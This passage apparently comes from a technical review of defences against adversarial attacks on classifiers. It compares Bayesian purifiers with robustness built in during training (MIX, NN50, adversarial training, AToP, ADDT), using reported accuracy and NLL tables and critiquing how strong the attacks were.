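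Rounding errors could also affect offPure more than onPure. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the density of an image at an ℓ2 distance of 6 from a stored digit is proportional to e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the code has to use logarithms throughout. OffPure divides by a separate total for each parameter sample, any of which could round to zero. OnPure divides by a single total for all samples, which is zero only if every sample's total is zero. Such rounding could inflate offPure's NLL in places, but it would not naturally lead to a ratio of five.

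The published NLLs are weak evidence that updating the weights improves calibration. They come from the only direct comparison of the two methods, so it is still unclear which is better calibrated.

### Filtering out unfamiliar images

Arce and colleagues also ran a test that does not use NLL, so errors in calculating NLL would not affect it. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images, and attacked both halves to confuse a filter based on entropy. PGD+ made the digits harder to classify and raised their entropy, while another attack lowered the entropy of the clothing images so that they would look familiar. They measured selective accuracy on the half of the images with the lowest entropy.

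A perfect filter would remove all the clothing, so selective accuracy would equal the system's accuracy on digits. If entropy carried no information, half the remaining images would still be clothing. If clothing counts as an error, since no digit is the right answer for a shirt, a system with 89% accuracy on digits would then score about 45%.

Both purifiers reduced selective accuracy when there was no attack, and onPure was only marginally better than offPure. This small difference is compatible with a real threefold gap in NLL, since two purifiers with such a gap could still rank inputs equally well. It would also be expected if the purifiers made similar predictions and the gap in NLL came from a mistake.

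Arce and colleagues attribute the weak results to simplifications in their purifiers. One that seems especially relevant is that both purifiers assume every input began as one of the stored digits. Given a picture of a shirt, they predict from the digits that could most easily have become that shirt. If one stored digit gets nearly all of the weight, the prediction is confident and its entropy is low, even though every stored digit is a poor match.

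The marginal likelihood L_s could reveal the problem, because it should be very low for a shirt under every parameter sample. But both formulas lose this information when they divide by the total. A defender could filter on the average of L_s instead of entropy, but an attacker who knew about the filter would then try to raise L_s.

### Did the attacks target the purifiers?

Arce and colleagues describe their attacks on MNIST as white-box. It is less clear whether the attacks followed gradients through the purifier as well as the network, and the results give some reason to doubt it.

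Increasing PGD from one step to 50 reduces the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6%, but reduces onPure's only from 83% to 81% and offPure's only from 80% to 77%. On Wine, onPure's RMSE is slightly lower under PGD1 (1.07) than on clean data (1.11). A robust system could produce such small differences, but so could attacks that fail to find a direction that increases the error.

The purifier's gradients might also mislead an attacker who does use them. When one stored image has nearly all the weight, small changes to the input hardly affect the prediction, and the gradient may round to zero. The random choice of 100 training inputs makes the gradient vary between runs, much as DiffPure's noise does. An attacker could avoid both problems by running a copy of the purifier with a larger σ, which spreads the weight over more stored images, and averaging the gradients over many random subsets.

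A simple calculation suggests that such an attack could succeed. Suppose the channel adds plain Gaussian noise, and the closest stored digit to an image of a 4 is another 4 at an ℓ2 distance of 6.0. Suppose the closest stored 9 is 6.2 from the image and 7 from the stored 4. The difference between the two squared distances starts at 6.2² − 6.0² = 2.44. If the attacker moves the image a distance δ in the direction from the stored 4 to the stored 9, this difference shrinks by 2 × 7 × δ, so the 9 becomes the closer match once δ exceeds 0.17. The budget in these experiments is more than ten times as large.

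A random subset would make this harder, because the attacker would not know which stored digits the purifier would use. A channel that simulates attacks would also change the distances. Even so, the example shows that purified predictions can be fragile in a way that an attack on the network alone would not reveal, because the best direction for an attack depends on the stored digits, not the network's decision boundary.

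An attack on the whole predictive distribution would test calibration more directly. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) had already developed such attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, along with others that change only a point prediction such as the mean. An attacker could use the first kind against the complete purifier to try to make its predictions overconfident without changing the most probable class.

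## How does purification compare with robustness built in during training?

Arce and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no purifier. Their proactive model passes every training input through the adversarial channel and learns parameters that predict the correct labels for the altered inputs. At test time, it runs its parameter samples directly on x′ and averages their predictions, as an undefended Bayesian network would.

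### The training objective

In onPure and offPure, the label depends on the clean input x. The proactive model links it to the attacked input x′ instead. A parameter setting θ is then more probable if it gives the correct label a high probability on average over the attacks that the channel might produce:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ E[ p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ) ]

Here p(θ) is the prior, and the average is over attacked versions x′ᵢ of training input xᵢ. This posterior is too complex to calculate for a neural network, so Arce and colleagues look for an approximate distribution q(θ) that maximises

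E[ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ) ] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

with the average taken over both θ and the attacks. The KL term keeps q close to the prior. Each training step draws a parameter setting, simulates an attack on each image in the batch, and adjusts q to make the correct labels more probable.

The second formula averages logarithms, whereas the exact posterior takes the logarithm of an average. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and a network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The exact penalty is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the second formula simplifies it to 1.20. Counting only the more damaging attack would give 2.30, so the simplified objective lies between average-case and worst-case training.

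Adversarial training follows from two restrictions on the proactive model. The channel must always produce the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, which reduces the average over attacks to a single term. The defender must also use a flat prior and keep only the most probable θ. Finding that θ means minimising

Σᵢ max [ −log p(yᵢ | x′, θ) ]

where the maximum is over all allowed x′. This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

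### When training and purification agree

Purification and robust training can lead to the same prediction, even though they make different assumptions about the label. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, so a sufficiently flexible network trained with the simplified objective minimizes its expected loss by learning the true probability of each label given x′. A Bayesian purifier calculates the same probability by averaging over the possible clean inputs. This argument requires a channel that depends on neither θ nor the true label.

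In the earlier linear regression example, a model trained on plenty of noisy inputs learns a slope of 1.6 and an output variance of 0.9. For x′ = 1, it predicts the same mean as the purifier, 1.6, and nearly the same variance.

If the defender instead fixes the output variance at 0.1, the correct value when x is known, the predicted mean is still right, but the standard deviation is 0.32 instead of 0.95. Arce and colleagues use a fixed variance in their proof that the two approaches generally give different predictions. Whether training captures the uncertainty about x therefore depends on how freely the model can increase its output variance.

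### Results on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues trained five versions of the proactive model on MNIST, each with a different channel. OS uses a one-step attack followed by Gaussian noise. MIX adds only noise to 40% of the images and divides the rest among one-step attacks with three different goals. NN uses attacks generated by a second network, which takes each image and its label as input and is trained to raise the classifier's loss. OS50 and NN50 are like OS and NN, but half of their training images are clean. The adversarial-training baseline also uses half clean images and half one-step attacks, but adds no noise.

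These are the results at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Clean NLL | PGD NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| OS | 84% | 58% | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| OS50 | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| MIX | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| NN | 59% | 47% | 9.24 | 10.70 |
| NN50 | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |

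OnPure (81%) and offPure (77%) are more accurate than MIX under PGD, but less accurate on clean images and under the other three attacks. OnPure would have higher overall accuracy than MIX only if more than about 42% of inputs were PGD attacks.

The PGD comparison may also favour the purifiers, since the attacks may not have followed gradients through them. MIX has no purifier in front of its network, and increasing the number of attack steps from one to 50 lowers its accuracy from 86% to 70%.

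More thorough training might close the gap. In a separate test of the MIX channel, Arce and colleagues increased the number of simulated attacks per image at each training step from one to 50, and accuracy under PGD attack rose from 67% to 83%. The standard deviations were 27 and 14 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain. Such large deviations also suggest that the main results could change considerably if the networks were retrained, even though those results have deviations of only a few points over three test sets.

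MIX has a lower NLL than onPure on clean images and under every attack. Its advantage over offPure is less certain, because if offPure's suspect scores were divided by five, offPure would have a lower NLL than MIX under PGD (2.14 compared with 2.88), though still a much higher one on clean images (2.04 compared with 0.22). MIX is not well calibrated under PGD either, since its NLL there is higher than the 2.30 of a uniform guess.

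In the test that mixed digits with pictures of clothing, MIX and NN50 had higher selective accuracy than both purifiers at every attack strength.

### Clean images and random attacks

Including clean images in training improved every score in the table. Clean accuracy rose by 12 points from OS to OS50 and by 37 points from NN to NN50. PGD accuracy also rose, by 9 and 13 points respectively, although OS50 and NN50 were trained on fewer attacks.

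OS50 and the adversarial-training baseline use the same proportion of clean images, yet OS50 has 67% accuracy under PGD and the baseline 14%. Arce and colleagues attribute this difference to the randomness of the attacks in OS50. A simpler possible explanation is that training on images with Gaussian noise can by itself make a network less sensitive to small changes. The comparison does not include a version trained on noise without attacks, which would show how much of the benefit comes from modelling an uncertain attacker.

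### How strong is the adversarial-training baseline?

The adversarially trained baseline seems weak. Its clean accuracy on MNIST is 87%, nine points below that of OS50, which trained on the same share of clean images. Under the attack that raises entropy, it is less accurate than the undefended network (79% compared with 89%). On the California house prices, its RMSE under PGD is 1.69, about four times the undefended network's 0.43, so its training probably went wrong.

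Arce and colleagues trained the baseline on one-step attacks because their own methods were trained that way. To check whether a stronger training attack would change the comparison, they trained another MNIST network on multi-step PGD. They concluded that it would not, because the network had 95% clean accuracy but only 15% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2.0.

The same network had 77% accuracy at a budget of about 1 and 41% at 1.5. Training on attacks smaller than 2.0 would explain such a steep fall. The attacks in MIX had a length of 1, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness beyond the budget used in training. The results therefore suggest that MIX is more robust to attacks larger than those it trained on, but they do not show how it compares with adversarial training at the full budget.

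On CIFAR-10, the baseline works properly with a small network, and the gap is much narrower:

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Clean NLL | PGD NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 44% | 0.38 | 1.51 |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 73% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| MIX | 91% | 79% | 0.35 | 0.62 |

With a ResNet-18, the baseline failed to train, reaching 41% clean accuracy and 5% accuracy under PGD. MIX reached 79% clean accuracy and 53% under PGD, and NN reached 76% and 58%. Arce and colleagues did not test any purifiers on CIFAR-10.

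These attacks may all have been mild. The undefended small network kept 44% accuracy at a nominal ℓ2 budget of 2.0, and PGD did hardly more damage than a single-step attack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had 1.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Either the attacks on the small network were weak, or its budget was measured on a different scale of pixel values.

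### Regression

The proactive models avoid the very large errors of the undefended network on regression tasks:

| Data and training | Clean RMSE | PGD RMSE | Clean NLL | PGD NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 1.15 | 22.88 |
| Wine, MIX | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| Wine, NN50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Energy, adversarial training | 2.41 | 6.26 | 1.33 | 13.09 |
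| Energy, MIX | 2.27 | 2.93 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Energy, NN50 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 1.75 | 3.48 |
| California, adversarial training | 0.31 | 1.69 | 0.44 | 3.67 |
| California, MIX | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| California, NN50 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On Wine, NN50's RMSE under PGD is about the same as that of always predicting the average score, so it avoids very large errors, but its predictions are no longer informative. The important difference from purification is that MIX and NN50 still make useful predictions on clean data, whereas the purifiers do not.

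On Energy, the purifiers have errors similar to MIX's under PGD and smaller ones under PGD+ (an RMSE of about 3.2, compared with 4.7 for MIX). MIX still has a lower NLL than onPure under both attacks. On California, NN50 has the lowest NLL under attack, and MIX has a higher RMSE under PGD than the undefended network.

### Purifiers that learn from attacks

A defender can also train the purifier on attacks and leave the classifier unchanged, as ADBM does. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pretrained generator that fills in missing parts of an image. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input and hides small random patches that cover a quarter of it, and the generator then rebuilds the image. The noise and masking are meant to break up the perturbation from any attack.

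Lin and colleagues then fine-tune the generator on images altered by a one-step attack. They minimise L_gen + λ · L_cls, where L_gen is the generator's original loss, L_cls is the classifier's loss on the rebuilt image, and λ is 0.1. The second term penalises a rebuilt image that looks realistic but belongs to the wrong class.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9% with a generator from a GAN, and from 44.7% to 59.2% with an autoencoder. Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that the purifier had not seen in training, including one that distorts an image's shapes instead of changing pixel values independently:

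| Defence, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Shape distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on all three | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against the other two kinds of attack. Li and colleagues similarly found that ADBM was competitive with adversarial training on familiar attacks and much more robust to unfamiliar ones. The size of AToP's advantage is uncertain, however, because AutoAttack greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness and could do the same for AToP, which is also randomized.

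Lin and colleagues also ran a stronger test, using PGD with EOT and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8%, so the purifier had most of its measured robustness before it was fine-tuned on attacks. With masks but no noise, accuracy was only 22.5% even after fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues also report that AToP made an adversarially trained classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. Croce and colleagues had found no gain in robustness when they re-tested earlier purifiers on robust classifiers, so the AToP result needs to be tested with an equally careful attack.

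ADDT (Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training), introduced in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, applies a similar idea to diffusion purifiers. It alternates between finding a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier misclassify the denoised input and training the diffusion model to remove that perturbation.

Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, which adversarial perturbations do not resemble. ADDT therefore replaces each value in the perturbation with a random Gaussian value of the same rank. For example, if the perturbation is (0.02, −0.01, 0.05) and the random draws are 1.3, −0.4 and 0.2, the result is (0.2, −0.4, 1.3). ADDT then mixes a little of this result with ordinary noise, and at DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting the result makes up less than 1% of the noise variance.

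The gains persisted under a stronger attack, except on ImageNet, where they nearly vanished:

| Purifier | 20 PGD steps, 10 runs per step | 200 PGD steps, 20 runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| DiffPure with ADDT, CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, ImageNet | 46.9% | 35.3% |
| The same with ADDT, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.8% |

The last gain amounts to about five images out of 1,024. On CIFAR-10, neither extra training on clean images nor training with perturbations chosen to increase reconstruction error improved results with a smaller diffusion model. ADDT's gain therefore came from targeting the classifier's mistakes, as ADBM's did. ADDT also raised accuracy against an attacker who knew the random draws, which suggests the purifier became better at removing perturbations.

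The scores for AToP and ADDT come from their developers. Arce and colleagues discuss AToP but do not include it in their experiments. Hoang and colleagues (2026) argue that a purifier should count as effective only if it withstands both strong adaptive attacks and an attacker who knows its random draws. ADDT's tests cover both conditions, but AToP would need a further test in which the attacker knows the masks and the noise.

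### What each approach needs

| Approach | Knowledge of attacks | What the defender trains | Extra data or models at prediction time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A type of attack and a budget | The predictive model | None | Unchanged |
| MIX | A range of attacks | The predictive model | None | Unchanged |
| NN50 | None specified; learns an attacker | The predictive model and the attacker | None | Unchanged |
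| DiffPure | Enough to choose a noise level | A diffusion model, often already available | The diffusion model | About 180 times as long on CIFAR-10 |
| SOAP | None; searches for a budget | A classifier with an auxiliary task | The auxiliary part, for some tasks | About 518 times as long on CIFAR-10 |
| onPure | A channel with a known density | Nothing beyond the ordinary model | Training inputs | About 1,500 times as long on MNIST, 5 times on Wine |
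| AToP and ADDT | Attacks that fool a classifier | The purifier | The purifier | Same as the purifier before fine-tuning |

Building in robustness during training added little time in the experiments of Arce and colleagues. On MNIST, training with MIX took 4.69 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.48 for ordinary training. Purifying a single digit with onPure added about 2.4 seconds, roughly what MIX added over 1,100 batches. For small tabular datasets such as Wine, onPure's extra time would rarely matter.

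Fine-tuning a purifier can take a long time if the purifier is slow. Lin and colleagues needed 62 seconds to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a GAN on them, but 144 minutes to do the same with a diffusion model, because training has to run the full purification process before it can calculate the classifier's loss.

Purification is easier to adapt when the threat changes. A defender using onPure can replace the channel without changing the network, whereas MIX would need new training to cover a new kind of attack. However, the defender must be able to write down the new channel's density, while proactive training needs only simulated attacks.
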